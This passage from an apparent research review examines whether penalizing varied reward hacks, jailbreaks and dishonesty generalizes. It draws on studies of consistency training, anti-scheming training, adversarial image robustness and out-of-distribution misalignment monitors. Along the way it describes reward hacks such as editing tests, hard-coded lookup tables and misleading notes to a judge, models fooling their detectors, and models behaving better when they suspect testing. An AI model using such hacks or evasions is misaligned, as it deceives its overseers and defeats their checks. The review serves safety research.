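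Developers can penalize only the failures that their prompts bring out. In Zhou and colleagues' data, one wording revealed about 53% of the failures that all five wordings revealed together, and about three wordings revealed 85%. If reward hacks behave similarly, a few rewordings of each task would expose many more hacks to the detector. The percentages depend on these particular wordings, though, and three of the four alternatives came from the same Chinese translation software. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

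Rewording also made models less consistent on harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts, the responses to 6% to 18% of them changed from an answer to a refusal. A penalty applied only to unsafe answers could reduce them simply by making the model refuse more often, which would not count as broad correction.

### Training across wordings

Testing many wordings is different from training on them. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contained irrelevant text. They took harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered inside a jailbreak, and trained the model to give its direct-request refusal to the jailbreak version too.

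With roughly 800 to 1,300 such examples, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test mixed jailbreak types from training with new ones, and the paper gives no separate rate for the new ones, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement extended to unfamiliar wording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a similar design. Its 100 test requests are new, but the jailbreaks have the same format as in training, so it tests transfer to new requests and not to new kinds of wording.

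However, the trained Gemini model answered substantially fewer harmless prompts that merely looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues think adding such prompts to the training data would solve this, but they didn't try it. They also tested preference optimization, the closest of their methods to a penalty. It often stopped at least as many jailbreaks but reduced helpfulness more.

Consistency training could apply to reward hacks if a model solved a task honestly under one phrasing and gamed it under another. In the duration task, the model might write a real function when prompted to "implement the function as described" and edit the tests when prompted to "make the tests pass". Training could then use the honest attempt as the target for both prompts. The method can't correct a hack that the model uses under every phrasing, and Irpan and colleagues warn that in that case it could make the model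 consistently unsafe.

Rewording can mislead the detector too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gave Llama Guard 3, a classifier that scores the safety of a model's responses, several versions of the same refusal. The average score stayed between about 0.96 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for at least one prompt, replacing the standard refusal with "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" changed the score by 0.99. A detector this erratic could penalize an honest attempt, or miss a hack, because of how the model worded its covering note.

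## Honesty training on many kinds of case

Dishonesty, like reward hacking, takes many forms. Several groups have trained models against some forms of dishonesty and tested them on others.

### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI, which ran the study, used these actions as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before acting.

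The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that they had designed to differ from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models' reasoning often showed that they suspected they were being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this suspicion makes covert actions less likely, so they couldn't rule out that it explains part of the improvement. If it does, some of what the models learned may resemble the "honesty-when-someone-can-tell" that Herd warns about.

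These rates also don't show how much the variety of scenarios contributed, because the trained models received the written principles along with the training scenarios. Anthropic's honeypot experiments showed that the quality of the responses can matter a lot even when the scenarios are equally varied.

### Turning one failure into many categories

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that builds a varied training set from a single example of bad behavior. The agent guesses what in the example caused the failure, then proposes new categories of query that might also cause it. Each new category differs from an existing one by at most two changes in topic or structure. The agent receives the model's failure rate in each category before it proposes more.

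Ten rounds of this produced roughly 50 to 60 categories for each failure. Each category had 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless counterparts. The agent kept about a tenth of the categories out of training, choosing ones that differed significantly from the rest. It then fine-tuned the model on good responses, mixed with ordinary training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

For sycophancy, most of the queries were conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer. In the harmless counterparts, the earlier answer was wrong and the model should accept the correction. A model that learned never to change its answer would fail on these.

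After training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave in on 5.3% of the harmful queries in the held-out categories and wrongly resisted the user on 1.1% of the harmless ones. On an external sycophancy test, its failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, hardly changed.

Sycophancy fell substantially on the external benchmark but remained far higher than on the held-out categories. One likely reason is that all of A3's categories derive from the same example, so even the dissimilar ones may have more in common with the training data than an outside benchmark does. The categories the agent chose for being dissimilar also aren't necessarily difficult. In the jailbreak experiment, for example, a simpler training method that didn't use A3's categories had a failure rate of 12.7% on the held-out categories and 19% on the others.

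Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a sycophancy dataset that Wei and colleagues had built from templates in 2023. This made the model more sycophantic than before on both sets of A3's queries, and it did worse on the external test too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive and generalizes better.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because any of several other differences could have contributed to the result. A3 had searched for queries on which this model failed, while the older dataset was written without reference to the model. The older data consists of templated prompts, and A3's is mostly multi-turn conversations. The training settings were also the ones that had worked best for A3's data.

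Another comparison sampled A3's own data at random, without the agent's adaptive weighting. Both versions drew on many categories, so the comparison tests the weighting, not the variety.

The results were also much weaker on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose sycophancy fell by just over two percentage points. The model lost other abilities easily during fine-tuning, so the agent gave 85% of the training budget to ordinary data, which left little room for broad honesty training to help.

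### One misleading cue or several

Experiments on misleading cues come closer to isolating the effect of variety. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) studied models that let a hint in the prompt change their answer, then give reasons that don't mention the hint. They asked GPT-3.5 questions without a hint, then trained it to give the same reasoning when a user suggested an answer. Irpan and colleagues later applied this method to jailbreaks.

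The researchers trained on that one kind of cue and tested eight others, using new question sets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer because of the cue. For the two cues marked with an asterisk, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model trained on its own answers to prompts without cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | After |
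|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?"* | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a planted wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An earlier example has the wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square marks a wrong answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Earlier bets suggest a misleading pattern | 34 | 33 | 25 |
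| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two answers swap places* | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the average effect of the others by 16 points. The control accounts for five of those, so about 11 came from the consistency training. The amount of transfer is hard to predict from how similar the cues look. Black squares have little obvious connection to a user's suggestion, yet training reduced their effect far more than that of a planted wrong answer.

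In their main experiment, Chua and colleagues also varied the user's suggestion, using 64 paraphrases and a negated version and moving it around in the prompt. The held-out effect fell to 63% of its original size, compared with 80% when they used a single version and 88% for the control. Relative to the control, varying the suggestion therefore produced about three times as much transfer.

This is some of the best evidence that variety itself can help, provided the number of training examples stayed the same. The effect is also larger than the shared-feature model predicts for a fixed amount of training. Perhaps a model that sees one sentence thousands of times learns to ignore only that sentence, while a model that sees many versions has to learn to ignore suggestions in general, which would help it with more of the other cues.

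The training didn't make the model more consistent than the control when the researchers paraphrased the question itself. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so resistance to suggestion also made the model worse at following some legitimate instructions.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compared training on one kind of cue with training on two. Their own method uses reinforcement learning and resembles a penalty. It samples many responses with and without the cue and gives each response to the cued prompt the reward

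r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is the share of responses that follow the cue, p₀ is the share that give the same answer without it, and T is 1 if this response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model chooses the suggested wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once the two rates match, both rewards are zero.

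Imran and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS 20B on arguments for a wrong answer, then repeated the experiment with a mixture of those arguments and wrongly labeled examples. For the reinforcement learning method, they kept the same configuration, so the same amount of training was split between two kinds of cue instead of one. They describe the results of the two experiments as similar overall.

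That comparison is close to the one this question calls for, and it shows no obvious benefit from variety. But the test is small, since going from one kind to two adds little coverage. Adding wrongly labeled examples to the training set also removed them from the held-out set, so the two held-out averages cover different cues. The results for the mixture appear only in charts, without a statistical test of one kind against two.

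The training method made a clearer difference on GPT-OSS. With one kind of cue, the reinforcement learning method reduced the held-out average, but Chua and colleagues' method did not, mainly because the model became more likely to defend a planted wrong answer. On Llama, the two methods did equally well.

Chua and colleagues' method, which trains by imitation, also made models much less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer, even if the cue was unfamiliar. This is probably because the models learned to copy responses to prompts without a cue, which never mention one. The tendency to leave out the cue therefore spread to new cases more reliably than resistance to cues did. The reinforcement learning method, which scored only the final answer, mostly avoided this problem, although GPT-OSS did become less likely to mention the cue it had trained on.

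*BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared training on one type of social bias, such as gender, with training on all types, and found results suggesting that the value of variety depends on the training method. Imitation generalized best when trained on all types, but preference optimization did about as well with gender data alone. Like a penalty, preference optimization pushes a model away from bad responses, so this result is a reason to doubt that penalties always need broad coverage. However, the experiment tested bias rather than dishonesty, and biases against different groups may have more in common than different reward hacks do.

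### Deception under pressure

The automated-researcher study also included deception. Chen and colleagues had their agents train Gemma-2-2B to improve on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that covers factual questions, text continuation and disinformation. MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it states in a neutral setting, to separate lying from ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that most leading models at the time scored well on truthfulness but often lied under pressure.

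The highest-scoring method also made the model more honest on DeceptionBench, which the agents never saw and which gives models different incentives to deceive. Chen and colleagues show the size of that improvement only in a chart, but they give figures for the Petri audit, where 10 is the worst score. The model scored 7.5 before training, 8.1 after training with a method near the bottom of the ranking, 5.4 with one from the middle and 5.7 with the highest-scoring method. The last two scores are within the margin of error, so above about the middle of the ranking, better MASK scores no longer predicted better behavior in the audit.

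The winning method trained on six kinds of example, including matched pairs designed so that the model can't succeed by contradicting whatever the prompt asserts. One prompt in a pair might state that the capital of Australia is Sydney and ask the model to continue truthfully, while the other is identical except that it correctly gives Canberra. The model has to correct the false statement and continue from the true one.

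Developers could use the same design for reward hacks. In the duration task, they could pair a prompt containing a faulty test that the model should repair with one containing a correct test that it should leave alone. Penalizing only the improper edit would encourage the model to distinguish the two cases instead of avoiding the test folder entirely.

The agents compared whole methods, so the result doesn't show which of the six kinds of example mattered or whether fewer would have worked. The three scored tests came from the same benchmark. The training may also have made the model worse at following precise instructions, since its score for this fell by roughly 10 points.

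Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that fairly generic honesty training transferred substantially. They trained models to answer honestly when users encouraged deception, then tested them in five settings unrelated to the training data. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to people who seem to intend harm. In another, a model secretly follows encrypted instructions and denies it. Training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

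Wang and colleagues show that a model can become more honest in unfamiliar settings without training on examples of each. But nearly half of the responses were still dishonest after training alone, and because the result is an average over five settings, one of them may not have improved. The study didn't set out to compare narrow and varied training data at a fixed size, so its main result doesn't show whether more variety would have eliminated the remaining dishonesty.

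Three of the five settings use models that these or earlier researchers had trained to lie or conceal something. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* that such models often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Training that appears to make such a model more honest could therefore partly be removing a trained habit of giving wrong answers. Wang and colleagues offer evidence that their models knew the truth, but accept that it isn't conclusive for the model that answers mathematics questions correctly only when given a password.

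### How far honesty resembles reward hacking

Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. This definition applies equally well to statements about geography, medicine and the model's own goals, so there could be a single feature that training can act on across topics. Such a feature would correspond to a large s in the shared-feature model.

There is some evidence for such a feature. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested simple classifiers on the activations of models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. In four of five models, classifiers trained on one set of questions separated honest from dishonest conditions almost perfectly on another. But the paper cautions that the classifiers may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*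 (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on models' own lies barely beat simple prompting on lies unlike those in training, so if all lies share a feature, it isn't always easy to learn.

Honesty may also be easier to restore in a model's answers than in its work. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that models become more honest the longer they reason, and proposes that deceptive answers are unstable. More reasoning may not discourage reward hacks, because it can also help a model find a flaw in the scoring.

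The common feature of hacks is less obvious. A misleading note to the judge in the duration task is a lie by Wang and colleagues' definition, but a lookup table or an early exit contains no statement. Those two resemble lies only if the model treats handing in code as a claim to have solved the task. If it does, honesty training might reduce all four families of hack, but otherwise it might affect only the note.

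Training can sometimes link hacks that otherwise have little in common. One of Wang and colleagues' settings comes from earlier researchers, who fine-tuned a model on documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model developed a general drive to please reward models, which also appeared in unfamiliar tests. The documents may have linked the biases by describing them all as things reward models like. But this training encouraged exploitation, so it doesn't show that penalizing an equally varied set of hacks would suppress it.

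Even complete honesty would not remove the incentive to hack. In the duration task, a model could write a lookup table, disclose this in its covering note and still receive the full reward, because the code passes the tests and the judge reads only the notes of failed attempts.

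## Adversarial robustness: training against one attack or many

The question about penalties has an older and more exact version in image recognition. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The usual defense is adversarial training, which searches for changes that make the classifier fail and trains it to label the changed images correctly. Researchers can train against one kind of change or several, then test the classifier on a kind they left out.

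### Three objectives

Let L be the classifier's loss, which is large when it gets an image x with true label y wrong, and let S be the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Training against a single set minimizes

max L(x + δ, y), over all δ in S

added up over the training images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of extending this to several sets. The average objective finds the most damaging change in each set and minimizes the mean of the resulting losses. The worst-case objective trains only on whichever of those changes does the most damage to the image.

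Training on a single set does not reward resistance to anything outside it. Under the average objective, strong resistance to some attacks can offset weakness against another. Suppose classifier P fails on 10%, 10% and 70% of images under three attacks, while classifier Q fails on the same 35% of images under all three. P has the lower average error, 30% against 35%. But an attacker who can pick the best attack for each image defeats P at least 70% of the time and Q only 35%, so Q does better on the worst-case objective.

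Penalties for reward hacks most resemble the average objective, except that each exploit family counts in proportion to how often the model uses it and the detector catches it.

### Trade-offs between kinds of change

Most of this research uses one of three limits on how much an attacker can change an image. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, an ℓ1 limit caps the total size of all the changes, and an ℓ2 limit caps their Euclidean length. An attacker alters every pixel a little under an ℓ∞ limit, but can alter a few pixels a lot under an ℓ1 limit.

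Tramèr and Boneh proved that resisting one kind of change to an input can rule out resisting another. In their example, one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each faintly correlated with it. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or add up the weak ones. A small change to every feature cancels the weak ones but can't flip the strong one, while a change concentrated on the strong feature flips it and barely affects the sum of the others. For the sizes of change they consider, every classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

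Results on real images were less extreme. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained on ℓ∞ changes was right 71.0% of the time under ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. One trained on ℓ1 changes scored 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks, so robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than the reverse. Worst-case training on both gave 61.1% when the attacker could choose either, about five points below what Tramèr and Boneh calculate would be possible without a trade-off.

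The classifiers trained on both attacks made no errors on their training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these classifiers may have memorized more because they couldn't learn features that resisted both attacks. That would be similar to a language model learning a separate ban for each family of reward hacks.

Resisting two attacks separately also doesn't guarantee resistance to a blend of them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained on both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts was right 83.8% of the time when the attacker had to choose one. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, its accuracy fell to 62.6%. Reward hacks often occur together too, so testing one exploit family at a time could miss some of them.

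### Training that hides the failures

The search for attacks in adversarial training usually follows the gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the loss. A classifier can therefore lower its training loss by making the gradient useless. Tramèr and Boneh found that classifiers trained on MNIST did this by learning to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient there is zero, so the search finds nothing, although a larger change to a few pixels would still fool the classifier. Worst-case training on all three kinds of change produced a classifier that seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but its accuracy was only about 52% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients.

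Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search. Instead of running a separate search for each kind of change, their method considers all three at every step and takes the one that raises the loss most. These are their CIFAR10 accuracies:

| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
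| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, combined search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training on all three attacks lost little robustness here compared with training on one. The combined search came within three points of the dedicated ℓ∞ classifier on ℓ∞ attacks and beat the dedicated ℓ2 classifier on ℓ2 attacks. On MNIST it scored 58.4% when the attacker could choose among the attacks, against 42.1% for the worst-case objective and 34.9% for the average. The worst-case objective therefore beat the average on MNIST but lost to it on the other dataset, so neither is a safe default.

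The ℓ1-only classifier was right 69.1% of the time under the search procedure used in its training, but only 8.4% of the time under a different procedure with the same ℓ1 limit. It had learned to defeat one way of finding its errors. Models in some of the penalty runs in *Steering RL Training* did much the same thing when they learned to fool their detector.

### Attacks left out of training

The last three classifiers were trained on all the attacks in the table, so their rows show how well one classifier can handle several known attacks. Performance on unknown attacks is more relevant to penalties for reward hacking.

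In a small experiment on MNIST, Maini and colleagues dropped ℓ2 changes from training and kept the other two kinds, and accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell by only two points. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because ℓ2 limits lie mathematically between the other two and the test used a gradient-based attack, the kind that overstates robustness on MNIST. They caution that there is "no principled reason" to expect a defense to work against changes it wasn't trained on.

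They also tested the CIFAR10 classifiers on ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. The classifier trained only on ℓ2 changes was right 82.7% of the time, while the three trained on all the attacks scored between 70.8% and 76.8%. Most of the ℓ2 classifier's lead came from its higher accuracy on clean images. Corruption lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points and that of the other three by between 7 and 10, so training on more kinds of attack brought no visible benefit.

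Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, held out much more. They trained on ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes or both, using photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, and tested on six other attacks, each at six strengths. Besides ℓ1 changes, these were warped images, changes made inside the JPEG compression format, a patterned noise, and simulated fog and snow. For each attack, the robustness score is

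100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

so a score of 100 matches dedicated training. The table gives the average score over the six attacks for the best setting of each kind of training.

| Trained against | Accuracy with no attack | Score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| ℓ2 | 76.8% | 50.7 |
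| Both | 68.4% | 50.9 |

Training on ℓ2 attacks alone also improved robustness to quite different attacks, raising the score from 14.0 to 50.7. Adding ℓ∞ attacks raised it by only another 0.2. At each step, the joint training used whichever of the two changed images gave the larger loss, so it added variety without adding training images, though it used twice as much computation. The choice of attack mattered far more than the number of attacks, since ℓ2 training beat ℓ∞ training by more than eight points.

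Going from one attack to two is a small increase, and the effective increase was even smaller if one of the two usually gave the larger loss. Still, the result is a reason not to expect every added family to help.

Training harder on a single attack eventually reduced robustness to other attacks. As Kang and colleagues increased the size of the ℓ∞ changes in training from 4 to 32 (on their scale of pixel values), the score on ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the score on unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only on ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this decline. If penalties behave similarly, pushing one kind of hack ever closer to zero could undo some of the reduction that had carried over to other kinds.

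Variety in ordinary training data also helped. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each image without searching for ones that cause failures, raised one standard network's score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. Adversarial training scores much higher, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which AugMix raised slightly.

These results are old and their accuracies are not current limits, but the underlying problem remains. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper on jailbreaks, cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's judgment that a decade of work on image attacks had brought "limited progress". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that perturbation limits such as ℓ∞ can't represent realistic variation in lighting, weather or rotation. In 2026 researchers were still proposing methods for mixed attacks,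 including *TaFD*, for attacks of different kinds, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, for a range of threat levels.

### Variety within a known jailbreak

Jailbreaks are closer to reward hacks than image attacks are, because the behavior being corrected is a language model's. They also take far more forms than three kinds of pixel change. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in real chat logs, grouped into roughly 5,700 clusters. Samples of 500 prompts from three existing safety-training datasets each contained only 66 to 84 clusters.

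The researchers used the tactics to build a dataset of 262,000 examples, containing plain harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless lookalikes of both. Training on plain requests made models safer against disguised ones and vice versa, and a mixture worked best. This supports training on both kinds of request, but it doesn't show whether thousands of tactics were better than a few dozen.

Peng and colleagues came closer to changing only the variety of training attacks. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, spread over different harmful requests. They trained a classifier on these attacks to screen prompts before they reach the main model. The classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the versions it had seen and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as the same strategy with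 a different code or more examples in the prompt.

When Peng and colleagues generated fewer variants, they repeated the existing ones to keep the dataset the same size. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time with only the original examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of variants. This roughly ninefold reduction therefore came from the variety of examples rather than the number of examples.

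However, the attacks varied only within six known strategies, and training included all six. For reward hacks, the equivalent would be training on a thousand ways of editing tests and then evaluating on a new way of editing them. The classifier also corresponds to the detector rather than to the penalized model. Developers could reasonably use the result to improve a detector, but it doesn't show whether the model would stop using other kinds of hack.

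### More kinds of jailbreak

Experiments that add new kinds of attack have produced mixed results. *TRIDENT* (2025) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same harmful requests disguised in different ways. Two of the training sets each used a single jailbreak method, and the third used many. The model trained on the varied set was the safest, and because the requests were the same, a wider range of topics is less likely to explain the gain. But one of the test attacks put requests in the past tense, as one of the single-method training sets did, so not every test used an unseen attack.

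*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) also reports a benefit from variety. Its method trains a model to draft an answer privately and check it for safety before replying. A model trained on examples from one source resisted two unseen jailbreak methods less well than a model whose data included three more methods. The more varied dataset was also larger, so either difference could explain the result. Quantity seems less important, though, because the paper's method did better across several attacks with 63,000 examples than ordinary training did with 262,000 from the same source.

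In the most direct test, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used preference optimization to train models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles of attack. Greater variety lowered the success rate of attacks in some cases, "but not significantly". This result deserves particular weight because preference optimization resembles a penalty. *BiasFreeBench* found something similar with social bias, where varied data helped training by imitation but did little for preference optimization. The benefit of variety in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* also came from imitation, but these few studies are not enough to establish a pattern.

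*AttentionSwitch* (2026) has the clearest held-out comparison. Its method adjusts a small selection of a model's attention heads, the components that control how the model combines information from different parts of a text. The researchers kept every setting the same and changed only the harmful examples:

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
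| Plain requests | 96.44% | 98.52% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.32% | 97.00% |
| Jailbreaks found by automated optimization | 97.18% | 97.96% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% |

Training on any one of the three kinds of attack worked about as well as training on the mixture. More than 96% of attacks were already rejected, so variety could not have helped much, but there's no sign that the narrow training failed to carry over to other attacks. This is possibly because the method has few adjustable parts, which limits its ability to learn exceptions. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually changes far more of a model, so penalties for some reward hacks may not carry over to others as well.

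Safety training on plain harmful requests isn't always enough to protect a model against jailbreaks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models that had become less safe after training on harmless reasoning problems. A small amount of this safety training made one of them much more resistant to three unseen kinds of attack, although those attacks still often succeeded. The training worked less well against jailbreaks from the WildTeaming project, and using the complete safety dataset gave a similar result. The paper concludes that the training data needs adversarial examples. The single-benchmark jailbreak searches by Chen and colleagues also suggest that adding more data of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

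The training method can also produce less variety than developers intended. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial training for language models often produces nearly the same harmful behavior each time, because the search aims at a fixed harmful answer. The researchers instead altered the model's internal activations to produce many different failures, and they report better resistance to jailbreaks. Their method changes how the failures arise as well as how varied they are, so the improvement can't be credited to variety alone. Khalifa and colleagues' models each kept to one kind of tampering, which would similarly limit the variety of penalties.

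### How far the analogy goes

An ℓ∞ limit defines exactly which changed images an attack may use, although researchers may fail to find the worst one. No comparable formula covers all the ways to game a scoring program. The worst-case objective can include only the families of hacks that developers have already identified, so a good result on it is weaker evidence about families they haven't identified.

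The correct answer is also clearer for images than for reward hacks. Kang and colleagues require that a person would still give the attacked image its original label, so a photograph of a dog with artificial fog added is still labeled a dog. But whether editing a test is a hack can depend on whether the test was faulty and what the user asked for. Penalizing every test edit would therefore penalize some legitimate ones, much like training a classifier on images with some wrong labels.

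Reward hacks should be easier to train against than adversarial attacks in one respect. Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off arises because the feature that resists one attack is useless against another. Exploit families don't conflict in this way, because a model that attempts the task honestly and reports failure avoids all of them. For example, a model can stop editing tests without resorting to hard-coded answers. Penalties can still discourage legitimate behavior, however.

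Adversarial training and penalties differ more in where their training examples come from. Adversarial training searches for the classifier's worst failures at every step, while penalties reach only the hacks that the model happens to try. Developers could copy the adversarial approach by training a second model to find hacks, as Beigi and colleagues did with their Hacker, and then using the hacks it finds as training cases. That would add variety that the model's own attempts lack.

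An undetected reward hack also differs from a missed image attack or jailbreak in that it keeps earning reward. An attack the search misses adds nothing to the loss, so the model's response to it changes only through what it learns from other examples. Results from adversarial training are therefore likely to overstate how much an undetected hack will decline.

A jailbreak comes from someone outside the model, and training the model doesn't make that person less interested in finding another. With reward hacks, the model being trained looks for the flaws itself. Penalties could in principle reduce its tendency to look for flaws at all, which would lower its use of families of hacks that no detector covers. They could also leave that tendency intact and only redirect it, as in Lyu and colleagues' rerouting experiment. Robustness experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because the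 model being defended gains nothing from a successful attack.

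## Separating the effect of variety from similarity between families

Suppose a model penalized for twelve families of exploits rarely uses a thirteenth. The variety of the penalties may have taught it something general, or one of the twelve may resemble the thirteenth so closely that penalizing that family alone would have worked just as well. Adding families makes such a resemblance more likely, so broad coverage can look effective even if each penalty affects only very similar hacks.

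In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared these two explanations in classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. Researchers could adapt their method to reward hacks.

### Seven failures missing from the training data

Existing safety classifiers were trained on so many known failures that it's hard to find one outside their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

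A classifier gives each conversation x a score S(x) and flags it if the score is above a threshold t. Feng and colleagues set t so that the classifier flagged 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged. These are the results for a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Test set | What the assistant does | Recall |
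|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a tool exists, or that a failed tool call worked | 0.6% |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly makes harmful tool calls, such as emailing out the user's data | 2.8% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% |
| Scheming | Reasons about a harmful hidden goal and how to avoid detection | 37.1% |
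| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behavior | 82.7% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but that average includes a set of unsafe conversations similar to those in training, on which the classifier's recall was 90.8%. The average across the seven unfamiliar sets is about 31%.

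Controlling may be more familiar than the other kinds of failure. When a language model checked the training data for each kind, it matched 7.8% of conversations to the description of controlling and at most 2.9% to any other description. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the checking model.

### Six narrow classifiers or one broad one

Feng and colleagues next added the test sets themselves to the training data. They trained seven narrow classifiers, S₁ to S₇, each on the original data plus one test set. For failure type i, the union recall is the share of conversations flagged by at least one of the six classifiers trained on a different type:

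union recall = P(S_j(x) > t_j for at least one j ≠ i)

They also trained seven broad classifiers, each on the original data plus six test sets. S₋ᵢ is the one whose training omitted type i, and its recall on that type is

all-but-one recall = P(S₋ᵢ(x) > t₋ᵢ)

In both formulas, x is a random conversation from test set i. Both measures use the same six added types, so both benefit if one of those types resembles type i. A higher all-but-one recall therefore suggests that the classifier learned something from the types together that it could not learn from any one of them alone.

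| Type tested | Nothing added | Best narrow classifier | Union of six | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 59.9% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
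| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The result for missing tools shows why the comparison is necessary. Training on the six other types raised recall from 0.6% to 30.7%, but training on hidden tool use alone raised it to 28.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from one similar type rather than from variety.

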